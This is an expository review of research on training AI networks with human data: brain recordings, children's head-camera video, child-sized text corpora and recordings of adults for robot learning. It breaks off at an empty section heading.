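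In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues tuned vision networks on recordings from six macaques. The more closely a network matched the monkeys' visual cortex, the more its answers resembled people's, and the harder it was to fool with tiny deliberate changes to a picture. But the benefits did not extend to kinds of object missing from the brain data, as they would have if the networks had learned a general bias.

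Some of these benefits are also possible without brain data. In *Learning from brains how to regularize machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) made networks more robust by training them to match activity in the visual cortex of mice. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the brain-trained networks relied more on coarse features of pictures and less on fine detail, and that blurring the pictures also improved robustness. Mice have blurry vision, so the recordings may just have taught the networks to ignore fine detail. Any study of brain data should therefore include a simple control such as blurring, as well as a control with scrambled recordings.

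A network can also come to resemble the brain more closely without seeing brain data. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted fMRI recordings of 94 people playing a game better than Llama's did. With recordings of people reading sentences, the improvement was barely significant. Da Pelo and colleagues report similarly high matches from models without Centaur's fine-tuning, so a good match is weak evidence that a model works like the brain.

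*WBE and DRL: a Middle Way of imitation learning from the human brain* (2018), by the writer Gwern Branwen, makes the more ambitious proposal of training networks to imitate brain activity as well as behaviour. This is a middle way between copying a whole brain in software ("WBE"), which is far beyond current technology, and learning everything by trial and error ("DRL"), which takes an enormous amount of experience. The idea resembles distillation, in which a small network learns faster from a large one's detailed outputs than from right answers alone. Brain recordings could similarly provide information that labels lack, such as differences in how a person's brain responds to two pictures labelled "dog".

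The argument is sound in principle, but distillation works well because engineers can read a teacher network's outputs exactly. A single fMRI measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and the signal lags their activity by several seconds. The studies above support the weaker claim that brain data can slightly adjust a trained network, but they are far from showing that a network can copy how someone thinks.

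### What an hour of each signal is worth

Participants in Asano and colleagues' study made an average of 443 usable decisions each in a typical session of 36 minutes and earned about £8.19 an hour. That comes to roughly 740 decisions an hour at just over a penny each. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so an hour of such choices yields at most about 740 bits.

The other rows below are illustrative calculations based on five seconds per odd-one-out judgement, a brain scan of 50,000 points every two seconds, and a headband with four sensors that each take 250 readings a second. The headband uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp.

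| Signal | Recorded in an hour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two options | 740 bits at most | About £8 in pay |
| Odd-one-out judgements | About 1,100 bits at most | Similar pay |
| fMRI | 90 million numbers | Often several hundred dollars of scanner time |
| EEG from a headband | 3.6 million numbers | The headband, then almost nothing |

The units for brain signals and choices aren't comparable, although the brain signals look vastly richer. Neighbouring points in a scan are highly correlated, much of the signal is noise, and some of the rest has nothing to do with the task. Choices also provide less new information than the maximum, since a language model can already predict many of them. Centaur's average improvement over Llama was 0.14 in log-likelihood, or 0.2 bits per choice. At 740 choices an hour, that would be about 150 bits an hour that Llama had not learned from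 text.

Nobody seems to have compared the signals by how much each pound spent improves a network on new tasks, which is the measure that matters for the proposal. The case for odd-one-out judgements is currently the strongest, because they are cheap and have improved learning outside the task that produced them. Sleep recordings would be the cheapest brain data to collect in bulk, since people wear the headbands for hours every night. But a sleeping person isn't looking at pictures or solving problems, so it is hard to see how a network could learn much about either from these recordings.

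### Consent to the use of brain data

People who buy a headband to track their sleep have agreed to receive a report on it, but they have not obviously agreed to let the company train an AI model on their recordings. Companies may rely on broad terms of service or argue that they have removed the names. Critics reply that few buyers read such terms, and that nobody yet knows what future models will be able to infer from old recordings.

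In a similar case in 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a customer's data. Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, had bought an EEG headset from Emotiv and objected to its keeping his data for research. In 2024, Colorado and California passed laws that add neural data to the sensitive information their privacy rules protect.

Records of choices raise a milder form of the problem. Psych-101 contains public data from earlier experiments, whose participants could hardly have expected their data to be used to train a model like Centaur. Asano and colleagues let people withdraw their data before release, and 10 of the 601 participants did.

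## Learning from what young children see and hear

Adults who are paid to pick the odd picture out of a set already have the inductive biases that researchers hope to copy. Young children are still acquiring these biases, and head cameras can record part of what they learn from. If a network trained on such recordings came to learn as children do, that would suggest that the biases come from the experience itself. If it didn't, the cause might be something the cameras miss, the way the network learns, or something children are born with.

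### The recordings

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) was the first large video collection to follow individual children for years. Three infants wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, producing 472 hours of video. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, assume that a young child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year. On that assumption, SAYCam covers only 2 or 3 per cent of each child's waking time in that period.

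BabyView is larger and still growing. Its 2025 release has 868 hours from 34 children aged about five months to five years, and its 2026 release has 2,701 hours from 51 children. The 868 hours are equivalent to only about three months of one child's waking experience. The dataset also includes motion-sensor readings that show how the child's head moved.

These videos are hard for a network to learn from. The camera shakes, things block each other from view, and the same few rooms appear again and again. Most vision models instead train on clear pictures of a huge variety of things.

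### Learning words from one child

In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of SAYCam video from a single child, less than a toddler's waking time in a week. Vong and Lake (2025) explain the method in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for what someone said at that moment. Training makes the two lists similar if the frame and the words come from the same moment, and dissimilar otherwise. To pick the utterance that goes with a frame, the network turns these similarities into probabilities with the same kind of formula as for the odd-one-out judgements.

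The network learns which object a word refers to without being told. A ball, for example, is more often in view when someone says "ball" than when someone says "spoon", and over thousands of moments this difference is enough to link the word to the object. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

The test asked the network to match a word to one of four pictures, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The network scored about 62 per cent on 22 categories in frames from the child's own videos, and about 35 per cent on 64 categories in ordinary photographs of objects. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) had already trained a model on raw footage from infants' point of view, but these results showed that a fairly generic network could learn the meanings of some words from a small part of one child's life.

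This child might have been unusually easy to learn from, so Vong and Lake trained separate networks on recordings from each of the three children. Only one child's recordings had transcripts at the time, so they used speech recognition to transcribe all three children's videos, producing about seven times as many utterances. All the networks learned links between words and objects. Accuracy changed only modestly with how the network processed language, and varied more from child to child.

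### Where word learning gets stuck

Later tests were more demanding. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two common types of model on 863 hours of BabyView. One matched pictures with words, as Vong and colleagues' network did, and the other learned to write captions. They also trained both types on similar amounts of other material. The test covered nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, using words from each model's own training data, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

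| Training material | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Head-camera video from adults | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Photographs with written captions | 66.5 | 61.9 |

So the models learned almost nothing about language from the children's video. Lin and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment, meaning that what people say around a child often has little to do with what the child can see. To test this, they assigned captions to the wrong photographs. The matching model's score fell from 66.5 per cent to 64.6 when half the captions were wrong, to 61.2 when three-quarters were wrong, and to 48.8 when all were wrong.

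This shows that alignment matters, but also suggests that it is not the whole problem. A model trained with three-quarters of its captions wrong still did much better than the one trained on BabyView. Captioned photographs differ from a child's video in other ways, such as clearer pictures and longer sentences.

Frank and colleagues found evidence of another problem when they varied the data used to train a model's vision. They used a simple matching model and 2,441 hours of video from the 2026 release of BabyView. In a test on 60 common objects, the model picked the right one of four photographs 81.6 per cent of the time when its vision was trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. It did far worse, though still better than chance, when its vision was trained only on the children's videos. Both kinds of vision could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the vision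 trained on children's videos seems to fail in the cluttered scenes where children hear the words.

Alignment also mattered in this study. A commercial AI model classified only about 10 per cent of utterances as referring to something visible, though a comparison with human ratings suggested the true figure was nearer 16 per cent. Training the best model on just those utterances raised its score to 88.8 per cent, while training it on the rest lowered its score greatly. But with good vision, the model could find those utterances by itself, so poor vision was probably a larger obstacle than poor alignment. The two studies used different tests, and Frank and colleagues tested only common nouns, so alignment may matter more for grammar and rarer words.

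The model also learned at a different pace from children. One-year-olds know few of the tested words, even though they have been awake for longer than the recordings last. In their second year, their vocabulary grows much faster than the model's score does with more data. This may be because children get better at learning words as they go, which would be the kind of acquired inductive bias the proposal aims for. Frank and colleagues' model has no obvious way to improve like this, because its vision is fixed and it learns only associations.

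### Learning to see by predicting the next moment

No child sees 1.7 billion internet images, so a fair comparison requires a network that learns to see from a child's experience. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) makes substantial progress towards this with a network called ZWM. "Zero-shot" means that ZWM performs a task without training on labelled examples of it.

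ZWM trains on pairs of video frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. It divides each frame into 1,024 square patches. It gets the whole first frame but only a random 10 per cent of the second frame, about 102 patches, and predicts the rest. Its training error is the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones.

Suppose a hand is pushing a cup across a table. The first frame shows the cup's colour and shape, so the network doesn't have to predict them. A few visible patches in the second frame show that part of the handle has moved to the right. To predict the rest of that frame, the network has to infer that the whole cup has moved and the table hasn't. The training therefore encourages it to treat how things look separately from how they move. Showing the network 10 per cent of the second frame's patches removes about 90 per cent of the prediction error, so these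 few patches contain most of the information about movement.

Once the network is trained, researchers can get other information out of it by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions with and without the change.

1. To track motion, they put a small mark on a point in the first frame. The predictions for the second frame differ where the mark reappears, which shows where that point has gone.
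2. To judge depth, they apply the same method to two pictures taken side by side, like the views from a person's two eyes. Nearby things shift more between the two pictures than distant things do.
3. To find an object, they take a still picture and move one patch of, say, the cup. The network predicts that the rest of the cup will move with the patch, and the pixels that move together make up the object.

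The network trained on 868 hours of BabyView was about as good as systems trained on labelled examples at tracking motion in real videos, and slightly worse than them on computer-generated videos. It was more than 90 per cent accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It separated objects about as well as some systems trained on a large labelled collection, but not as well as the best one. It scored nearly 100 per cent on most parts of a test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand removes the one supporting it.

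The physics score is less impressive than it sounds. The network was given the hand's future movement, and its prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the first frame was. A network could therefore pass by predicting that the object would move roughly the right way. The test also covers only a fraction of a second and does not measure object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist.

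Aw and colleagues then trained the network on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It did about as well on most tasks as the network trained on all 34 children. Its performance was similar when it saw the videos only once, in order of the child's age, with some shuffling within each day. This is impressive because networks often forget earlier material when they train on data in order. The results are good evidence that a few months of ordinary visual experience contain enough information to learn these abilities.

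### Whether the data or the training objective did the work

Aw and colleagues also trained V-JEPA2, another video model, on BabyView. Like ZWM, it learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, but it predicts an abstract summary of each part instead of its pixels. It did worse than ZWM at tracking motion, and unlike ZWM it didn't get close to a perfect score on the physics test. The standard version of V-JEPA2, trained on far more video, did nearly as well as ZWM on physics. So V-JEPA2's objective can work, but it seems to need much more data.

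The comparison isn't entirely fair to V-JEPA2. To get answers from such a model, researchers usually train an extra component on labelled examples. Without labels, Aw and colleagues had to use simple substitutes, and they accept that a poor score doesn't mean the model has learned nothing useful.

A more controlled experiment used the same videos and changed only which parts of the frames the network was shown during training. The network did substantially worse when it was shown part of both frames instead of all of the first and little of the second. Aw and colleagues combined each of two training methods with each of two methods of extracting answers, and the full ZWM method gave the best results on motion, depth and objects. With a more conventional extraction method, the network was only about as good as other leading models that learn without labels.

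Changing the training data had less effect. ZWM did nearly as well with BabyView as with about 670 hours of varied internet video, or with about 7,000 hours from a mixture of sources. These results give no sign that children's experience is especially good training material. The training objective seems to have let the network learn from video that other methods use poorly.

Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025), in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, also found large differences between networks trained on the same child's videos. To measure how much each network had learned about objects, they trained a simple classifier on its output. A network trained to describe different views of a picture in the same way recognised 73 per cent of objects in frames from the child's videos, while one trained to fill in missing parts of a video recognised 59 per cent. On a separate set of toys,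 the scores were 81 and 33 per cent. They also proposed hiding the parts of each frame that fall in the eye's blind spots, but this worked about as well as hiding parts at random, which suggests that copying a detail of human biology doesn't necessarily improve learning.

These results favour better algorithms and built-in structure over richer data as explanations of why children need so little data. Aw and colleagues similarly suggest that evolution may have supplied the learning method and the procedures for extracting answers, while experience supplies the content. Their own system works this way, because the researchers wrote a procedure for each task. A critic could fairly say that these procedures contain some of the understanding credited to the network. For example, the procedure for finding objects assumes that parts that move together belong to the same object.

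### Physics that more video did not teach

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA2, on all 472 hours of SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys2, a set of paired videos. One video in each pair is physically possible, and in the other something impossible happens, such as an object vanishing while out of sight. A model gets the pair right if its predictions are worse, on average, for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

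| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| VideoMAE, which predicts missing pixels | SAYCam | 53 |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 54 |
| V-JEPA2 | Mixed sources, over 1.7 million hours | 52 |
| People | None | 96 |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that networks may also need information about the actions behind what the video shows. A child who drops a spoon knows that she let go of it, but a network trained on the video has to infer this. SAYCam doesn't record children's movements separately, though BabyView's motion sensors do to some extent.

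The experiment is weaker evidence against children's video than it may appear. Training on over 1.7 million hours of other video didn't help either, and when every model scores close to chance, the test can't show which training data are better. The scoring may also have missed some of what the models had learned. Their errors followed almost the same pattern for the possible and impossible videos, so small random differences could decide which one counted as more surprising. ZWM's results show how much a network's measured performance depends on the way researchers get answers out of it.

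The two studies test different kinds of physical understanding, so their results are compatible. ZWM predicts what a visible object will do in the next fraction of a second, while IntPhys2 often requires memory of objects that are out of view. Aw and colleagues' network takes only two frames as input and has no such memory. The researchers name longer videos and hidden objects as the next step. Infants under a year old show some understanding of hidden objects, so neither method yet reproduces an important part of early learning.

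### Concepts that make later learning easier

The order in which infants learn concepts may help them learn. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, argue that simple concepts make harder ones easier to learn. For instance, while infants are learning to recognise hands, they also learn that hands make other objects move. They learn to follow someone's gaze and later use it to predict what that person will do. Ullman's earlier model of hands and gaze started from an inborn cue, while the newer work measures how much such concepts help a learner who already has them.

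Treger and Ullman tested whether a network could learn the concept of animacy, meaning that something is alive and able to act. Each example was a short series of pictures made from icons. An actor, such as a girl or a suitcase, moved towards one of two objects, and then the objects swapped places. Animate actors followed the object they had chosen before, while inanimate ones went back to the same place. The network had to predict whether the actor would go left or right. Treger and Ullman trained two versions, which differed only in whether the actor came with a label saying "animate" or "inanimate". The network had to learn what the labels implied, since they had no meaning for it at first.

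With 320 training examples, the network with labels got every test question right, and the one without labels got about 80 per cent right. With four times as many examples, the network without labels still got only 87 per cent. In a longer version of the task with unfamiliar actors, the input included each actor's earlier behaviour. The network with labels again got every question right, and the one without got 65 per cent.

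A single concept greatly reduced the amount of data needed. But the researchers supplied that concept, including correct labels for the unfamiliar actors, and the labels revealed which of two rules to apply. The experiment used no video of children's lives. It shows how useful a concept can be to a learner that already has it, but not how a network could learn it from experience.

Aw and colleagues' network hints that ordinary video might provide something similar. When it predicted how an object would move, several of its internal components consistently tracked the hand moving the object, even though nobody had labelled hands for it. However, the researchers had revealed where the hand would go, so the hand was also the most useful clue available.

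### What the recordings teach about people

Nearly all of these results are about objects. Aw and colleagues tested motion, depth, the boundaries of objects and simple physics, and Frank and colleagues tested names for common things. Neither study tested whether a network had learned that people have goals, let alone that they can have false beliefs. Infants expect an agent to want a particular object, but networks trained on animations mostly failed to learn this. A natural next step would be to test a network trained on BabyView for the same expectation, although the test shows cartoon shapes and the training videos show real homes.

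The recordings contain relevant evidence. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 143 hours of infants' video in which faces were common early on and hands became more common later. A child sees people reach for things, look for things and hand things over thousands of times. But a head camera shows only roughly which way a child is facing, not which of the visible things she is looking at. It doesn't record what she wants or expects, or what other people believe. A network could probably ignore other people's beliefs and still predict most scenes, as in the pedestrian simulation.

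Understanding people might also help a network learn words. In Frank and colleagues' data, about 10 per cent of the recorded moments had speech that referred to something visible, but only 7 per cent had speech that named it. Most of the difference came from remarks like "look at that!" A model that can only match words with pictures can't learn from these remarks, but a child can by following the speaker's gaze or pointing finger. Lin and colleagues list several things that current models fail to use, including such social cues, the links between words and actions, and the fact that people often talk about what has just happened or is about to happen.

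### What models learn from child-sized amounts of text

Text is a simpler way to test how much a network can learn from the amount of data a child gets. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard 100-million-word collection includes about 29 million words of speech to and around children, along with children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles.

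These models learn a lot of grammar. The usual test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that a human-sized dataset is enough for learning robust rules of language, but that the methods that achieve this do not yet resemble how people learn.

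The models are much weaker at other things. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing would score 50 per cent, most scored in the low to mid fifties. Charpentier and colleagues also wanted to test models by giving them instructions or examples in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn that way. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The most important limitation for the proposal is that child-sized amounts of text, though enough to teach a network grammar, haven't yet taught one to pick up new tasks quickly, as large models and children can.

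It is unclear how much these models understand about beliefs. In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) tested two of them on written versions of classic experiments with children. On one version of the story about a moved object, both got 64 per cent right. On another, the model trained on 10 million words got 36 per cent and the one trained on 100 million got 64 per cent. But each version had only 11 questions, so this is a difference of three answers.

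### Whether anything has beaten plain text

Speech to children seems like good training data, because parents use short sentences and repeat themselves. An influential 2021 study found that English models could learn grammar better from it than from the same amount of text from sources such as Wikipedia. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in English, French and German, with two types of training and three grammar tests. The advantage appeared in only some cases, so the earlier result may depend on the language, the model or the test.

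The 2025 competition also allowed training on pictures or on a larger model's feedback. The scores below are averages of results on language tasks and measures of how closely the models resembled people, such as whether the same words were difficult for both. The organisers supplied the baseline models for comparison.

| What the model learned from | Best baseline | Best new model |
|---|---|---|
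| Text, up to 100 million words | 43.5 | 39.0 |
| Text and a larger model's feedback | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| Text and pictures | 31.1 | 19.9 |

The poor results with pictures don't show that seeing is useless for learning language. Half the words in the standard collection were picture captions, so the models had less conversation and fewer stories to learn from. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the ready-made picture data they supplied held the models back, and there was only one entry. But other studies had similar results. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* describes models that beat earlier picture-and-text baselines, but it still found that such models did worse on tests of language alone. When Lin and colleagues trained language models further with BabyView's pictures, the models' scores on language tests fell slightly or substantially, depending on the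 type of model.

The evidence for feedback is somewhat better. The best text-only baseline used a design that had won the previous competition, while the feedback baseline used GPT-2, which is older and simpler. GPT-2 scored 36.2 when trained on plain text alone, and 37.3 when a larger model also corrected its attempts to continue a passage. Its score for human-likeness rose from 17.1 to 20.4, but its score on language tasks fell slightly, from 55.4 to 54.1. In the winning feedback entry, the model finished stories and a larger model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity.

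For the 2026 round, the organisers ended the separate categories for pictures and feedback, though entrants could still use both. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that there had been too few entries, that no feedback entry had beaten the text-only models, and that no picture entry had beaten the baselines. The organisers added one new category, for models trained on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best score posted by September on grammar tests of this kind in any of those three languages was 80.75 per cent, on the English test BLiMP, in the ordinary 100-million-word category.

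## Learning from recordings of adults at work

Unlike the children in the previous recordings, adults at work already have skills that a robot could copy, such as folding shirts and repairing phones. But video of adults also shows movements without the actions behind them, which Su and colleagues suspected was why their networks learned so little physics from video. Companies that train robots on recordings of adults have found several ways to reduce this problem.

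### The missing labels

A robot moves by sending commands to its motors many times a second. A video of a woman unscrewing a bottle cap shows the cap turning, but it doesn't include the commands that would make a robot's fingers do the same. Text doesn't have this problem, because the words a writer chose are on the page for a network to predict. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that public recordings for robotics, video games and computer use lack the labels a network would need to learn behaviour the way it learns from text.

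Their solution was to label a small amount of video and use it to label the rest.

1. They paid people to play the video game Minecraft for about 2,000 hours, and recorded every key press and mouse movement along with the screen.
2. They trained a network to work out from the video alone which keys the players had pressed.
3. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet.
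4. They trained a second network on the labelled videos to predict what a player would do next.

The second step needs much less data than the fourth because the labelling network can look at later frames, as *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) explains. If the player's inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. Predicting that key press in advance requires some idea of what the player is trying to do.

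The trained network could do some things in the game straight away. More importantly for the proposal, further training with rewards taught it tasks that a network starting from scratch could not learn at all. Watching people had given the network a useful bias about what to try, at least within that game. If a reward comes only after ten right choices in a row, a learner that makes the right choice a tenth of the time will get the reward once in ten billion attempts, while one that makes it half the time will get it once in 1,024.

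The network's memory covered only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. A player might walk back to a cave they saw a minute earlier, but the network could not connect the walk with the earlier sighting. This made it hard for the network to learn that people act on beliefs they formed earlier.

### Latent actions

Another method, which needs no labels at first, trains two networks together on pairs of frames taken a moment apart. One network takes both frames and encodes the change between them in a very short code, called a latent action. The other is trained to reconstruct the second frame from only the first frame and the code.

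The code must be short for this to work. If it has four symbols with eight possible values each, there are 8^4 = 4,096 possible codes, which is 12 bits of information. A small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million bits, so the code can't contain the second frame. The networks do best if they use the code for what the first frame doesn't show, such as "the hand moved left and closed".

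A robot's network can then learn to predict these codes from ordinary video. Afterwards, it learns which motor commands go with which code from a smaller set of robot recordings. Nvidia, which makes chips and robot software, used latent actions in training its 2025 robot model GR00T N1 because human videos lack motor signals. According to Nvidia's summary of LAPA, a related method, learning from about 181,000 unlabelled videos improved performance on real robot tasks by 6.22 per cent and made pretraining more than 30 times as efficient.

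The weakness of latent actions is that a code can describe any change in the picture. If the person wearing the camera turns her head or a colleague walks past, much of the code may describe that movement instead of what her hands are doing.

### Tracking hands

The most direct solution is to track people's hands while filming them. In *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which recorded the position of every finger joint in three dimensions. They collected 829 hours of precise recordings of 194 tabletop tasks, from tying shoelaces to folding laundry. For video from ordinary cameras, software has to estimate hand positions afterwards, which is less accurate but works on far more footage.

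*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two, giving 20,854 hours of footage. Most of it came from homes, shops, workshops and factories. For each moment, software located the camera and 21 points on the hand. It then calculated how the wrist had moved since the start of a short sequence, which removed the effect of the wearer's head movements, and converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The network learned to predict these wrist and finger movements from the picture and a written instruction.

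When the researchers left out the finger movements and trained a network on wrist movements alone, the robot it controlled often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

To see how much the amount of footage mattered, they trained networks on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. The error in predicting people's hand movements in new videos followed a simple formula:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

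The paper defines D as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared differences. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the footage lowers it by 0.002.

The researchers then trained each network on recordings of a person steering the robot through five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck or moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. They used 100 recordings for most tasks. The average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished work, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human footage to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. This comparison is better than one with an untrained network, because even the weakest network had learned from human video.

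Zheng and colleagues found no sign that returns diminish from one doubling of the data to the next, though each extra hour helps less than the one before. By their formula, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours improves predictions no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Human footage also worked best with a second stage of training on matched recordings, in which people and robots did 344 similar tasks at the same kind of table, filmed from the same angles. These recordings included about 50 hours of people and only 4 hours of robots. They taught the network how the movements it had seen people make correspond to the robot's own.

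### Nvidia's GR00T 2

In November 2026, Nvidia introduced a larger model called GR00T 2. It predicts how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do, so it can learn from videos that have no motor commands. For example, it can learn what happens when a part touches a slot.

The training data include about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of people using a hand-held gripper and 23,500 hours of people steering robots, according to Nvidia figures reported in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (Yi, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu. As Nvidia increased the amount of human video, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

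Nvidia's announcement, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), emphasises how quickly GR00T 2 learns. Without demonstrations, it completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once. Yi reports an average success rate of 40 per cent on the same test, which is lower because it includes the failed attempts at tasks that count as completed. With one demonstration of each task, the average rose to 71 per cent, and with five to 95 per cent. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time.

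### General bias or practice at similar tasks

The table shows how the two systems did on tasks for which they had few or no robot demonstrations.

| System and task | Demonstrations of that task | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| EgoScale, folding a shirt | 1 by robot, 100 by people | 88 |
| EgoScale, unscrewing bottle caps | 1 by robot and 100 by people for each bottle | 55 |
| GR00T 2, 50 tasks | None | 40 |
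| GR00T 2, 50 tasks | 1 for each task | 71 |
| GR00T 2, fitting and wetting filter paper in a funnel | By people only | 65 |
| GR00T 2, assembling a toy truck | With a hand-held gripper only | 60 |

These results show that the networks needed fewer examples to learn something new, which is the most direct test of an acquired bias. In EgoScale's two tasks, networks failed if their training left out the human footage or the matched recordings. Zheng and colleagues describe large-scale human demonstrations as providing "strong inductive biases".

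The bias also carried over to a different robot. Zheng and colleagues tested the Unitree G1, a smaller robot whose hands have three fingers and seven movable joints. Training on human footage first raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks, putting a pen in a bin and putting plates in a rack. A network that had only memorised how to move one particular hand would not have helped. However, they had to include some recordings of the G1 in the matched stage, and GR00T 2 likewise needs some general movement data from any new robot.

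It is less clear how new the tasks were. Zheng and colleagues credit their one-demonstration results to movements that the new tasks shared with the matched recordings, which included other kinds of folding, for example. The human footage covered 6,015 tasks, so it probably also showed people doing something close to most of the tests. Baxter's theory predicts a gain in this situation, where the new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones.

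Recordings of adults at work can give a network a bias about how to handle objects. Nobody has shown that this bias helps with anything else, such as learning a game or a language. The networks also had little need to learn why people act as they do. In EgoScale, the network received the goal in a written instruction, so it never had to infer one.

There is also no comparison with an equal amount of other training, such as training on ordinary internet video. Both systems started from models already trained on pictures. The increase with more human footage shows that the footage helped, but not that first-person recordings of people were the best way to get the improvement.

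### A general model that controls robots

Models built for other purposes can now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 by writing and running code. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only its notes and programs. It then tried ten new scenes with a different room, layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart.

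Astra learned from its own practice and could apply what it learned in new rooms, which seriously challenges the idea that robots need vast numbers of human recordings. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, also ranks general language models first and second, above every model designed for robots. Like Astra's scores on unfamiliar games, this ranking doesn't show how much text contributed.

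Astra's failures also suggest what recordings of people might add. None of the nine models reliably loaded a dishwasher, and none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Playing a tune depends largely on working out what to do and then moving precisely to known positions. Picking up a heap of clothes depends on how soft things move when touched, which is hard to describe in words but which recordings of people show. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving GR00T 2 the same simulated tasks.

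General models are also slow. Yi reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action on another robot test, while a fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.124 seconds. Nvidia therefore combined the two types, using a general reasoning model to plan the work and check the result, and GR00T 2 to move the robot. The combination assembled each of three kinds of toy successfully in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. Text and recordings of behaviour seem to contribute different things here, which supports the proposal's first claim better for physical skills than for reasoning.

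### Recordings of computer screens

The missing-label problem is smaller on a computer, because software can log each key press and click while it records the screen. The Minecraft network was trained on screen recordings. It received the same image as a player and acted through the same mouse and keyboard controls, 20 times a second. A network could learn to use office software in the same way, by predicting where people click next. It would learn how to operate programs, though not necessarily what their users believe.

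*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that learns about a user from screenshots and other records of their activity. A model that processes both images and text writes statements about what the person is doing, knows, believes and prefers, and gives each one a confidence score. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them. In one example, it inferred from messages with a friend that the user was preparing to attend a wedding. An assistant built on the system uses the statements to suggest and carry out useful tasks.

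Shaikh and colleagues asked participants to judge the statements the system had made about them. Participants rated about three-quarters of the statements accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score. The system was also well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. An assistant can therefore act on a confident guess and ask the user about a doubtful one.

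Asking users is a sensible check because they know the most about what they believe and want. But people tend to accept vague statements about themselves, so a high score may partly reflect how vague the statements are. A statement can also be accurate but require little inference. Someone who writes to a friend about what to wear to a wedding has almost said that she is going to one, whereas inverse planning can infer that a person holds a false belief from where they walk, without any words.

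The system also gets its prior from a model that had already learned about people, mostly from text. Recording the screen only gives it more evidence about one person, so the system makes good use of existing inductive biases rather than acquiring new ones.

The system could still supply the belief labels that recordings of people usually lack. Suppose a user searches the wrong folder three times, and the system asks whether she thought the file was there. If she says yes, her answer can be stored with the recording as a label for a false belief.

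### How companies collect the footage

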